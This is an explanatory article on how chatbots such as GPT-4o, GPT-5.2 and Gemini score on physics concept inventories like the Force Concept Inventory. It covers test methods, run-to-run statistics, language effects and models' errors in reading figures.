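# How well generative AI performs on physics tests, concept inventories and tasks that require reading figures

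## The tests, the AI systems and how a model is made to sit a test

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers began giving AI chatbots the tests that physics students take. Teachers wanted to know whether students could use chatbots to do their coursework, and whether they themselves could trust chatbots to tutor or mark. The studies used multiple-choice tests of understanding, university exams, short essays and Olympiad papers. Their results depend a good deal on the type of test, the model and how the researchers presented the questions.

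### Concept inventories

A concept inventory is a research-based multiple-choice test of understanding in one area of physics, usually with little or no calculation. More than 60 exist for physics and astronomy, according to *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (Madsen, McKagan and Sayre, 2019). The most widely used is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), which was presented to teachers of introductory mechanics in *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992). The 1992 test had 29 questions. The current version dates from 1995 and has 30, according to the page *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)* on PhysPort, a website that distributes such tests to teachers.

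On every FCI question, students must choose between the answer that follows from Newton's laws and several that appeal to common sense. In one, a large truck collides with a small car, and students must choose which vehicle exerts the greater force on the other. The two forces are equal by Newton's third law, but many students choose the truck because they think of a collision as a struggle that the heavier vehicle wins. Wrong options written to match a common misconception are called distractors. Hestenes and colleagues listed 28 misconceptions and matched each to the options that suggest it. They considered errors more informative than correct choices.

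Developers identify common wrong ideas by interviewing students or setting them open-ended questions, then write distractors in the students' own words. They check with new students that people who pick the correct answer do so for the right reasons, show the questions to physicists, revise them, and try the test on large numbers of students. Even so, when Swackhamer interviewed 20 high-school students about their FCI answers, he found that Newtonian choices made for non-Newtonian reasons were fairly common. He and his colleagues concluded that most scores set an upper bound on understanding.

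A test meant to tell students apart works best with questions of medium difficulty. Designers measure difficulty as the share of people who answer a question correctly. According to *Validation and analysis of the coupled multiple response Colorado upper-division electrostatics (CUE)* (2015), the usual ideal is halfway between the guessing rate and 100%. With five options the guessing rate is 20%, so ideally 60% of students get the question right. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (Traxler, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) found FCI questions far from this ideal, including three that more than 80% of the students in its sample answered correctly and two that fewer than 20% did.

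Difficulty also depends on who takes the test. In *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015), a Norwegian study, average scores after teaching ranged from 72% to 86%, and one strong group found so many items easy that the FCI was of doubtful use as a final test for them. Similarly, an inventory can hardly be used to tell which of two AI models is better once both answer nearly everything correctly.

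The purpose of an inventory is to judge teaching more than individuals. Teachers usually give it before a course and again at the end, and compare classes by the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

gain = (post-test − pre-test) / (100 − pre-test)

In the 1992 data, scores in regular first-year physics classes at Arizona high schools rose from 27% to 48%. That is 21 of the 73 percentage points they could have gained, or a gain of 0.29. Scores in an honours class that Wells taught by his own method rose from 42% to 78%, a gain of 0.62. A chatbot takes no course between two tests, so AI studies report its absolute score. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on 54 inventories and acknowledge in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* that using absolute scores departs from normal practice.

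### How other tests differ

University exams mostly require symbolic or numerical calculation, and scores on them may not match scores on concept inventories. Madsen and colleagues note that students who do well on an inventory typically also do well on textbook problems, but many students solve textbook problems by rote and then fail the conceptual questions. Early chatbots, by contrast, were poor at arithmetic, which inventories mostly don't require.

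Exams also often require written solutions, which someone has to mark. Paul, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?*, gave four AI systems free-response questions from Advanced Placement physics, a US programme of college-level courses for high-school students. Essays have no answer key, so a marker has to judge their argument and prose. Olympiad papers consist of long, hard problems for selected secondary-school students. They give partial credit, and the human contestants' results are on record. Machine-learning benchmarks are collections of problems, sometimes thousands, that engineers use to compare models. They usually lack student scores and the research behind an inventory's distractors.

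### How a model takes in a figure

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. A multimodal model also accepts images. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2025), a comparison of 15 models, outlines the usual arrangement, in which a separate network, the image encoder, turns the picture into vectors and the system then aligns these with the vectors for the text. In a common design, the encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small squares and produces a vector for each, adjusted to take account of neighbouring squares. The model then processes these vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the text.

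A whole test question can be reduced to a few hundred tokens this way. Polverini and Gregorcic used 102 screenshots, each with a short instruction, which came to 300 input tokens per question in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 970 in GPT-4o. Some newer systems can crop and re-read the image, but in the others every later step works from those vectors alone. If the encoder has not captured the point where a line crosses an axis, correct physics cannot recover it. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which image encoders gave nearly identical vectors to visibly different pictures.

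### Temperature and reasoning mode

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Temperature, written *T*, controls how random the draw is. If the model's raw score for token *i* is *z*ᵢ, the probability of drawing that token is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.7, a common setting in the physics studies, they become about 88% and 12%, and as *T* approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%.

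Reasoning mode is a setting in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On one pass through Polverini and Gregorcic's 102 questions in mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced roughly 4,000 reasoning tokens and 600 reply tokens per question. A user can also ask for step-by-step working in an ordinary prompt, so a model with reasoning mode off may still give a long explanation.

OpenAI's software does not let users set the temperature of GPT-5.2 while its reasoning mode is on. Tufino and colleagues wanted a temperature of 0.7 for every model, so they ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. Google's Gemini 3 models ran with reasoning on by default. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on their 21-item inventory in tests between December 2025 and January 2026. With reasoning on, it averaged 85–86%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 89%. Most of the apparent gap between the two companies' models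 therefore came from the reasoning setting, and a score is hard to interpret unless the settings are reported with it.

### From screenshot to answer key

Most inventory studies give the model a screenshot of each question, including the wording, options and any figure, so that it gets what a student would see on paper. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) instead transcribed the text of 1,203 textbook problems, retyped the equations and attached only the figures as images. Transcription removes the risk that a model misreads a printed word or symbol, but it makes the test somewhat less realistic.

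Researchers send each question through the provider's programming interface and start a new session for every attempt, or run, so that earlier answers don't become part of the input and each run is independent. Models tend either to answer an item correctly every time or to repeat the same wrong option, so average scores settle quickly, and researchers have reduced the number of runs per question from 60 in early work to 30 and then 10. Reid and Galloway, in *Whither A.I. Tutors in Physics?*, gave GPT-4o each FCI question ten times and got 69%, the same figure Kortemeyer and colleagues had reached with three runs.

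The prompt usually specifies a reply format so that a script can extract the chosen letter. Polverini and Gregorcic had the model end its reply with a line giving only the letter, and told it to answer N if no option seemed correct, to discourage guessing. They counted N as wrong. Kortemeyer and colleagues also counted missing or invalid answers as wrong; in their study, 0.6% of replies contained no valid response. The script compares the letter with the answer key, and in most studies the scoring ends there. A correct answer reached by misreading the figure or by wrong reasoning, called a false positive, therefore earns full credit.

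Textbook problems have no multiple-choice letter to extract, so Bralin and Rebello used a second model, GPT-5, to compare each solution with the printed answer. They checked 600 of its grades by hand, found 14 mistakes (2.3%), and included this error rate in the uncertainty of their results.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has three items and a model makes ten runs at each.

| Item | Correct runs | Item score *p* | Variance between runs, *p*(1 − *p*) |
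|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 0 |

The mean score is (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.0)/3, or 57%. To calculate the spread, Polverini and Gregorcic treat each answer as a biased coin toss with probability *p* of success, add the variances of the items and take the square root. Here the variances sum to 0.21, so the standard deviation is 0.46 of a question, or 15 percentage points on a three-question test. This is how far the score on a single pass typically falls from the mean. In seven of the ten passes the model gets A and B right and scores 67%; in the other three it gets only A right and scores 33%.

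The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 15.3/√10, or 4.8 points. It measures the uncertainty in the mean of 57%. More runs would shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same.

All the variance comes from item B. Item C contributes none, because always failing is as consistent as always succeeding. A model that answers each of the three items correctly 57% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 29 points, so by this measure it looks much less reliable. Yet someone who asks this second model the same question several times will probably notice that its answers disagree, while repeating item C to the first model only produces more wrong answers.

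Gemma 3-4b, a small free model from Google, scored 25.0% on a 20-item optics test in mid-2025, with a standard deviation of 0.0. It got five questions right in every run and the other fifteen wrong in every run. GPT-5.2 with reasoning off averaged 73% but got one question wrong in all 30 runs.

Zero variance does not prove that a model can never succeed, though. Tufino and colleagues report Wilson intervals, a standard method that gives sensible limits on a proportion even near 0% or 100%. For an item with no successes in *n* runs, the upper 95% limit is 1.96²/(*n* + 1.96²). The true success rate could still be as high as 11% after 30 failures, 28% after ten and 56% after three. Three runs per question can therefore give a good average over hundreds of questions, but only a very rough estimate for any one of them.

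Published standard deviations also need care, because they can measure different things. The 15 points above measure variation between runs. The item scores of 100%, 70% and 0% have a standard deviation of about 42 points, which measures variation between questions. The standard deviation of 37 points that Tufino and colleagues give for GPT-5.2 also measures variation between questions, so it cannot be compared with the roughly 3 points that Polverini and Gregorcic give for most models on their whole set.

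The run-to-run standard error also does not account for the choice of questions. A different three-item test might have contained no item like C. Bralin and Rebello included variation between problems in their uncertainties, which were large for single chapters. On the ten figure problems in the chapter on straight-line motion, o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, averaged 46% with an uncertainty of 25 percentage points.

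### Comparing a model with students

Many of these studies compare the model's result with a post-instruction score, the average of students who take the inventory after being taught the subject. The comparison depends heavily on which students supply that average. In 1992 the FCI average after teaching was 48% in regular Arizona high-school classes and 77% in a regular Harvard course, so a model with 60% would score higher than the first group and lower than the second. Kortemeyer and colleagues took their student scores from the available literature and warn that these are not necessarily representative.

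Test conditions also differ between classes and AI studies. Madsen and colleagues tell teachers to keep the original wording and question order and to allow the recommended time, because otherwise classes can't be meaningfully compared. AI studies usually give the model each question separately, sometimes in translation and sometimes with an extra answer option such as N.

Even a fair comparison of average scores doesn't show which questions the models and students each get right. GPT-5.2 failed the question about the speed of a drone measured from a moving boat in all 30 runs, while about 84% of first-year students at the University of Trento answered it correctly, although their overall average was only 62%. Only about 31% of the students correctly answered a question about a pendulum in free fall, which both Gemini 3 models got right in every run. GPT-5.2 also chose the same wrong answer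 to the drone question every time, and it was not the wrong answer that students chose most often.

This makes an inventory score weaker evidence of understanding for a language model than for a student. The developers interviewed students to link particular answers to particular ideas, and nobody has done that work for a language model. A student who understands relative motion well enough to beat the class average on hard questions will rarely miss the easy ones, but a teacher cannot assume the same of a language model and has to check its results question by question.

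## Scores on published concept inventories

### The Force Concept Inventory from 2023 to 2026

Chatbot scores on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) go back to January 2023, when *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (Kortemeyer, 2023) reported that ChatGPT answered 18 of the 30 questions correctly. The test's developers consider that score, 60%, the level at which a student has only just begun to use Newtonian ideas coherently. ChatGPT made several errors that beginners also make. For instance, when asked about a moving object that receives a push, it chose the path that heads straight off in the direction of the push, which ignores the object's earlier motion.

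ChatGPT could read only text at the time, and 20 of the FCI's 30 questions refer to a figure, so researchers had to describe the figures in words. In question 7, a ball swings in a circle on a string, the string breaks, and students choose the ball's path from five drawn on the figure. In *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) wrote a version in which the ball is moving north when the string breaks and the options are compass directions. He avoided the word "tangential" because a language model might choose it just because it is associated with circular motion. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, wrote that the ball would follow the tangent but gave the tangent's direction as east. GPT-4, released in March 2023, consistently and correctly answered north.

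West left out seven questions because describing their figures would have changed the task. Two of them show the positions of moving objects at successive moments. A description has to list these positions as numbers, which turns a question about motion into a calculation. On the remaining 23 questions, GPT-3.5 got 15 right in February 2023 and GPT-4 got 22 right in March. *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (West, 2023), a follow-up that April, included the seven questions to allow a comparison with Kortemeyer's score. GPT-3.5 again got 15 right, but out of 30, and GPT-4 got 28. Among students who took the FCI at the end of West's 2018 course, GPT-3.5 would have ranked at the 39th percentile and GPT-4 above the 96th.

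Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, gave GPT-4 the whole 30-question test 14 times. Its average score was 83%, or about 25 questions. It answered 19 questions correctly in every run and missed each of the other 11 at least once. Those 11 included six of the ten questions for which the team had transcribed a figure, but only five of the remaining 20.

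This is ten points below West's 93% for GPT-4, and the two studies' results also differ on particular questions. GPT-4 got question 20 wrong in all 14 of Kieser and colleagues' runs but right in West's test. Question 26, about a box pushed across a floor, had the opposite result. GPT-4 always answered it correctly for Kieser and colleagues but got it wrong for West, who traced the error to an unstated assumption. GPT-4's answer would have been correct if air resistance mattered, and it answered correctly when West added that air resistance was negligible. The two teams wrote their own descriptions of the figures, and Kieser and colleagues evidently tested in a language other than English, since they print ChatGPT's replies in translation. A score on a transcribed test therefore depends partly on how the transcriber words it. For example, Kieser and colleagues' description of the breaking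 string contains the word "tangentially".

The comparison group for GPT-4 was 121 German engineering students who had not yet had the mechanics lectures. These students averaged 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing, so they are a poor basis for comparison.

Kieser and colleagues also asked whether GPT-4 could stand in for students when researchers try out a new test. When they told it to answer as a tenth-grade pupil or as an engineering student, it averaged about 24.3 correct answers in either role, almost the same as the 24.9 it got with no role. Scores fell considerably only when the prompt described a particular misconception, such as the belief that a thrown object carries a force with it. West likewise found that GPT-4 kept its correct answers when told to pretend it did not know Newton's laws.

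Scores fell once models could accept images and researchers began sending screenshots. GPT-4o got 69% in early 2025, well below GPT-4's score two years earlier with described figures, probably because researchers had interpreted the figures for the model when they described them. Gao, Merzdorf and colleagues reported a similar score in 2025 in *An Assessment of ChatGPT 4o's Performance on Mechanical Engineering Concept Inventories*, where GPT-4o answered 20 of 30 questions correctly. It got all ten questions without a figure right, but only ten of the twenty with one.

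Newer models have since made up part of the loss. Reid and Galloway, who had reproduced the 69% for GPT-4o, got 86% for GPT-5.2 in 2026. Their slides don't include the reasoning setting, which matters because reasoning mode raised GPT-5.2's score on Tufino and colleagues' inventory by about 12 points.

GPT-5.1 did worse in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). Deutsch and Oca sent it screenshots of 20 selected FCI questions, each 100 times, and it answered 76% correctly. But they restricted its output to a single letter, so unlike GPT-4o in the test by Kortemeyer and colleagues, it could not write out an explanation before choosing. The selection of questions also differed, so the ten-point gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 cannot be attributed to the models alone. GPT-5.1 answered eleven questions correctly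 in all 100 trials and three more in 98. It got three others wrong every time, and the remaining three averaged 44%.

| Study | Model | Date | Figures | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kortemeyer | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | January 2023 | in words | 30 | 60% |
| West | GPT-3.5 | early 2023 | in words | 30 | 50% |
| West | GPT-4 | spring 2023 | in words | 30 | 93% |
| Kieser and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2023 | in words | 30 | 83% |
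| Kortemeyer and colleagues | GPT-4o | early 2025 | as images | 30 | 69% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | published 2025 | as images | 30 | 67% |
| Deutsch and Oca | GPT-5.1 | published 2026 | as images | 20 | 76% |
| Reid and Galloway | GPT-5.2 | presented 2026 | as images | 30 | 86% |

The rows with images better indicate the score a student would get by photographing the test. All these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, so even the 86% score is probably out of date.

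### GPT-4o on 54 inventories

The FCI covers only forces and motion. To cover more topics, Kortemeyer and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 54 inventories from PhysPort in early 2025, using every available translation, for a total of 35 languages. They included only inventories with a certain amount of published validation research and an available answer key. The resulting 3,662 screenshots contained 4,674 questions, as some showed several linked questions. They submitted each screenshot three times and collected 14,022 answers. They prompted the model to copy out the question, write its reasoning and only then choose an option.

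GPT-4o averaged 71% on the 53 inventories available in English. It scored lowest on a test of geometrical optics (27%) and highest on a survey about density and the long version of a thermodynamics survey (both 97%). By subject, it did best in thermodynamics (85%), astronomy (80%) and scientific reasoning (79%), and worst in laboratory skills (35%).

The subject explains only part of the variation in scores. In quantum physics, GPT-4o scored 86% on one conceptual survey but 32% on the Quantum Mechanics Visualization Instrument, which consists almost entirely of graphs of wave functions and potentials. In optics, scores were 27% on a test built around ray diagrams and 84% on another inventory.

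GPT-4o beat the published average for undergraduates after instruction in 69% of the cases where one existed, counting each language version of an inventory as a separate case. Kortemeyer and colleagues point out that this mostly means it scored above 50%, since inventories are designed to be of medium difficulty. On almost every inventory, some students still outscored GPT-4o, as did graduate students and postdoctoral researchers where their scores had been published.

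Laboratory skills was the only subject in which GPT-4o fell below the student average, but the evidence for this is thin. Only one of the category's two inventories, on processing data, has a published student average. Students averaged 39% on it, against 33% for GPT-4o in English and 40% in Spanish. The other inventory, on measurement uncertainty, normally gives partial credit for some wrong answers, but Kortemeyer and colleagues gave none, which lowered GPT-4o's score. The low scores suggest that GPT-4o was weak at these questions, but they hardly establish that it was weaker than students.

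### Differences between languages

The FCI is the best test for comparing languages because PhysPort has it in 32 languages. GPT-4o scored 74% in Portuguese, 73% in Polish, 72% in Italian and 69% in English. It did worse in Chinese (57%), Persian (52%), Thai (47%) and Bengali (39%), and it scored 22% in Tamil and 20% in Punjabi, about what guessing would give. The small differences at the top mean little. Portuguese beat English by about one and a half questions out of 30, and English gave the best score on 27 of the 36 inventories available in English and at least one other language.

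Poor physics in Punjabi is only one possible explanation for the 20% score. The questions came as screenshots, so GPT-4o had to recognise the script before it could understand the words. The prompt was always in English because prompts in other languages made the output format unreliable. The researchers also could not check most of the translations. GPT-4o answered 93% of the Punjabi questions entirely in English. Of the non-English versions, it answered only the Portuguese and Spanish ones mostly in the language of the test.

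In most languages, though, GPT-4o tended to fail the same questions as in English. In other languages, it got 82% of answers right on questions where all three English runs were correct, 48% where two were, 33% where one was and 18% where none were. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in the physics or the figures, which are the same in every translation. Punjabi and Tamil are the clear exceptions. On questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly in English, it got only 20% right in Punjabi and 26% in Tamil, probably because of the language or the script.

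### Questions that depend on a figure

Kortemeyer and colleagues also sorted the questions by the role of the figure. Some questions have no figure, some have a figure that just illustrates what the text already explains, and some, called required-image items, cannot be answered without information found only in the figure. With all languages combined, GPT-4o scored 81% on text-only questions, 79% on questions with an unneeded figure and 49% on required-image items.

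The small difference between 81% and 79% suggests that an extra picture in the screenshot does not by itself lower the model's score. The comparison cannot show that difficulty reading figures caused the other 30 points of the drop, because the 49% and the 81% come from different questions. A question that needs a figure often also requires the student to imagine a rotation, follow a light ray or compare slopes. A model might fail at this even with a perfect description of the figure, just as GPT-3.5 failed to keep track of the compass directions in West's study when no picture was involved. Questions that need a figure might also be harder for everyone. The published student average on the geometrical optics test, for example, is only 18%, and an inability to see the diagrams is not a plausible explanation.

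The total also gives more weight to tests available in more languages. Each FCI question counts 32 times, once per language, so the FCI supplies about a fifth of all the questions, while each question on an English-only test counts once.

The mixture of subjects cannot fully explain the gap, because GPT-4o did worse on required-image items than on text-only questions in every subject. Other studies have found similar gaps. On the four inventories and one classroom test that Gao and colleagues used, GPT-4o correctly answered 82% of the multiple-choice questions without figures and 44% of those with figures. On textbook problems, Bralin and Rebello found that o4-mini got 96% right without figures and 79% with them. But the questions with figures in these studies were also different from those without, so the results make the gap more certain but don't show what causes it. To isolate the effect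 of the figure, researchers would have to give a model the same information once in words and once in a picture.

Bralin and Rebello also found that accuracy on figure problems varied widely by chapter. O4-mini averaged 17% on seven figure problems in the first chapter on waves and 100% on eight in the chapter on gravitation. The presence of a figure is therefore a poor predictor of failure unless one also knows what the model must read from it.

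### Repeated wrong answers

Kortemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-4o repeated the same wrong answer across runs far more often than random guessing would produce. Most inventory questions have five options, four of them wrong. When GPT-4o got a question wrong in all three runs, it chose the same wrong option each time in 53% of cases, against about 6% by chance (1/4 × 1/4), and three different ones in 8%, against about 38% by chance (3/4 × 2/4). When it got two runs wrong, the two wrong answers agreed in 66% of cases, against 25% by chance.

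The chance figures are approximate because wrong options are seldom equally tempting and not every question had five options. Still, the differences are much too large for this to explain them. Kortemeyer and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4o chose the same wrong options as students, so the finding does not show that it shares students' misconceptions.

FCI question 7, about the ball on the string, is the most extreme example. Its five answer choices are paths shown only in the figure. In 96 attempts across 32 languages, GPT-4o chose the correct path once and the same wrong path 88 times, although its explanations were often physically reasonable. Yet in 2023, GPT-4 had correctly answered West's version, which described the paths in words.

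Later models still had trouble with this question. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, altered the wording and the figure so that the correct letter was a different one, and gave the question to several OpenAI models 40 times each. The models were right in the following shares of attempts:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Correct |
|---|---|---|
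| GPT-4.1 | not applicable | 20% |
| o4-mini | default | 10% |
| o3 | default | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | minimal / low / medium / high | 0% / 12.5% / 20% / 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | minimal / low / medium / high | 37.5% / 52.5% / 80% / 77.5% |

Nearly all the explanations correctly stated that the ball would leave along a tangent, but the models then picked the wrong arrow. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to the medium setting but did little for GPT-5-mini, which chose the same wrong arrow in 35 of 40 attempts at the highest setting. These results come from one question, so they don't show how common such failures are.

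Deutsch and Oca tested whether students notice such errors by showing 38 engineering students two wrong solutions by GPT-5.1, both to questions on which it usually chose the same wrong answer. Of the 38, 36 rejected the first and 34 the second. However, 12 of them also rejected a correct solution to a question on electricity and magnetism, so some of their success may have come from general suspicion. Students who used AI more often were less accurate at judging the solutions, but this evidence is weak because the study used only four solutions and a small group of volunteers.

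### Fifteen model configurations and their costs

In mid-2025, Polverini and Gregorcic tested 14 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-4o, which was already an older model. They tested one model both with and without reasoning, for a total of 15 configurations. The 102 questions came from four inventories, on electricity and magnetism, motion graphs, quantum mechanics and geometrical optics. Polverini and Gregorcic chose these inventories for their figures, and all but two of the questions require the model to interpret one, so the scores do not measure the models' general knowledge of physics.

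The table gives the average over ten runs and the cost of sending all 102 questions once. "Reasoning" means the provider counted reasoning tokens separately.

| Configuration | Reasoning | All 102 questions | Geometrical optics | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 76.2% | 45.5% | $1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 75.8% | 51.5% | $4.68 |
| o4-mini | yes | 71.5% | 39.5% | $1.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 66.8% | 39.5% | $0.85 |
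| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 62.5% | 38.5% | $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | no | 57.0% | 38.5% | $4.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 53.8% | 33.0% | $0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no | 53.7% | 37.0% | $0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 52.5% | 38.5% | $0.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 48.2% | 35.5% | $0.03 |
| GPT-4o | no | 42.8% | 36.5% | $0.40 |
| Gemma 3-27b | no | 35.5% | 14.0% | free |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | no | 28.2% | 15.0% | $0.16 |
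| GPT-4.1 nano | no | 25.0% | 30.5% | $0.03 |
| Gemma 3-4b | no | 21.0% | 25.0% | free |

The four highest scores came from models that used reasoning. None of Anthropic's models did, so it is hard to compare the companies. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its score by about four points overall and one point in optics, at 2.7 times the cost. But its replies were longer with reasoning off, at 1,200 tokens per question against 700, so it may have done some of the same reasoning in the reply.

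Geometrical optics was the hardest test, with an average score of 35% across all configurations. The best score was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51.5%, or about ten of the 20 questions. By contrast, o4-mini reached 92% in electricity and magnetism, and o3 reached 88% on motion graphs. The optics questions require a model to follow rays through lenses and mirrors and to estimate distances and angles. Polverini and Gregorcic suspect that such demands affect scores more than the branch of physics does, but they cannot confirm this because they scored only the models' answer letters and did not analyse the explanations.

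Cost was only loosely related to performance. O3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same score, but Gemini cost three times as much. Claude Opus 4 scored three points more than GPT-4.1 mini at about 48 times the cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were the two most expensive models. Gemini was expensive because it produced so many reasoning tokens, which accounted for $4.03 of its $4.68 cost. Claude produced none, but its output tokens cost $75 per million, compared with $10 for Gemini and $1.60 for GPT-4.1 mini.

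These costs are trivial for one student. For a course of 200 students who each send 20 such questions, the total at mid-2025 prices would be about $184 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4 with GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1 mini would get nearly half the questions wrong, so the saving would be of little use for tutoring or marking. The free Gemma models did even worse, and Polverini and Gregorcic consider them unsuitable for teaching physics with figures.

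GPT-4o took the same four inventories in both large studies, which gives a rough idea of how far scores depend on the method.

| Inventory | Kortemeyer and colleagues | Polverini and Gregorcic |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and magnetism | 66% | 57% |
| Motion graphs | 55% | 50% |
| Quantum mechanics | 32% | 22% |
| Geometrical optics | 27% | 37% |

The optics scores probably differ because Polverini and Gregorcic used only the main part of each question, while Kortemeyer and colleagues also included the part that asks for the reason. On the other three tests, Polverini and Gregorcic used a later version of GPT-4o and got lower scores. They added the option to answer that none of the choices was correct, and they used a minimal prompt, whereas Kortemeyer and colleagues told the model to work carefully and consult the figures more than once. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered.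 Because scores for nominally the same model differed by five to ten points, a gap of that size between two models in separate studies is no evidence that one is better.

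## What the models' explanations show about their wrong answers

The letter a model chooses doesn't show why it got a question wrong. But chatbots usually explain their choice, so several groups of researchers have read the explanations and classified the mistakes. They check whether the model described the figure correctly, used the right physics, and gave a final answer that followed from what it had written.

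### Motion graphs

In October 2023, the month ChatGPT began to accept images, Polverini and Gregorcic gave it 26 multiple-choice questions about graphs of position, velocity and acceleration (*Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, 2023). They uploaded a screenshot of each question 60 times, always in a new chat with no other prompt. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, averaged 41.7%, a little below the 47% averaged by 471 students in a high-school-level course.

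They then read 780 of the replies, half the total, and judged the description of the graph separately from the reasoning. They judged reasoning more strictly, counting any error or incomplete statement against it, while a description failed only if it was missing or contained an explicit mistake. Even so, 70% of the replies had correct reasoning and only 31% had a correct description.

| What the reply contained | Wrong answers (453) | Correct answers (327) |
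|---|---|---|
| Graph misread, reasoning sound | 59% | 30% |
| Graph misread, reasoning faulty | 26% | 17% |
| Graph read correctly, reasoning faulty | 10% | 5% |
| Both correct | 4% | 48% |

About 85% of the wrong answers contained a misreading, but so did 47% of the correct ones, so the 85% figure alone exaggerates how often misreading was to blame. Still, misreading made a much bigger difference to ChatGPT's failure rate than faulty reasoning did. ChatGPT answered wrongly in 72% of the replies with a misreading and 28% of those without one, compared with 69% of the replies with faulty reasoning and 53% of those with sound reasoning.

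One question shows a velocity–time graph for a lift and asks how far the lift travels in the first three seconds. The distance is the area under the line, which rises steadily from zero to 5 m/s at 3.75 seconds. The lift is therefore moving at 4 m/s after three seconds and has travelled ½ × 3 × 4 = 6 metres. ChatGPT proposed a correct method in every run but got the answer right in only 10% of them, because it misread the line. When Polverini and Gregorcic described the graph in words instead, ChatGPT was right in all 60 runs.

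Another question shows a horizontal line on a velocity graph and asks for the best description of the motion. ChatGPT always read the graph correctly as constant velocity, but then typically concluded that the object had a constant, non-zero acceleration. It answered correctly 5% of the time. For students this was the easiest question on the test, and 70% got it right.

*Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2024) compared eight chatbots on the same test in spring 2024, with 30 runs per question.

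| Chatbot | Access | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | free | 58.6% |
| ChatGPT-4 | paid | 42.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | paid | 34.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | free | 25.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | paid | 22.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | free | 18.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | free | 17.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | paid | 15.6% |

Half of the chatbots scored close to the roughly 20% expected from guessing, and paid chatbots did not always score better. Polverini and Gregorcic scored only the final answers in this study, so the comparison doesn't show what share of the failures came from misreading. Some results suggest indirectly that misreading contributed. The chatbots did best, averaging 95%, on a question that asks for a suitable method rather than a value from the graph. A tool that let ChatGPT-4 run its own calculations did not help (40.9% with it, 42.4% without), partly because the model often fed it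 misread numbers. GPT-4o answered the constant-velocity question correctly in every run but the lift question in only 10% of runs.

These scores are now out of date. By mid-2025, the best model in the larger comparison by Polverini and Gregorcic scored about 76% on 102 visual physics questions. But that comparison also graded only the letter of each multiple-choice answer, so it doesn't show which kinds of mistakes had become less common.

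### Electricity and magnetism

In *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations*, Polverini, Melin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment, in which 30 of the 31 questions have a figure. They ran the test 60 times with GPT-4 in April 2024 and 30 times with GPT-4o in May. They scored every reply twice, first by the letter the model gave and then by the answer its text described.

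| | By letter | By meaning | Letter and text disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.2% | 60.7% | 26.8% of replies |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.0% | 10.8% of replies |

The average for 12,214 university students was 53.4%, so GPT-4 was below the students by one method and above them by the other.

A coordination error is a final answer that does not follow from the model's own stated reasoning. On a question whose options are labelled arrows, GPT-4o concluded that the direction was "to the left" but gave the letter of a different arrow. Most of these errors occurred where the options were laid out as a picture, so the model may have misread the layout. On a question whose options are six graphs of a voltmeter reading, GPT-4o always described the right graph but failed to pick it. That question accounts for 3.1 of the 7.2 points that GPT-4o gained when scored by meaning.

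Polverini and colleagues then looked for three other kinds of mistake in GPT-4o's 420 replies to the 14 questions on which it scored below its average. Two people coded each reply independently and agreed on 89%.

Visual errors, or wrong descriptions of a figure, appeared in 32% of the replies. On one question that depends on a circuit diagram, 83% of the replies described the circuit incorrectly. A model that gets the wiring wrong is unlikely to reach the right answer, even if it uses the correct rules for current and voltage.

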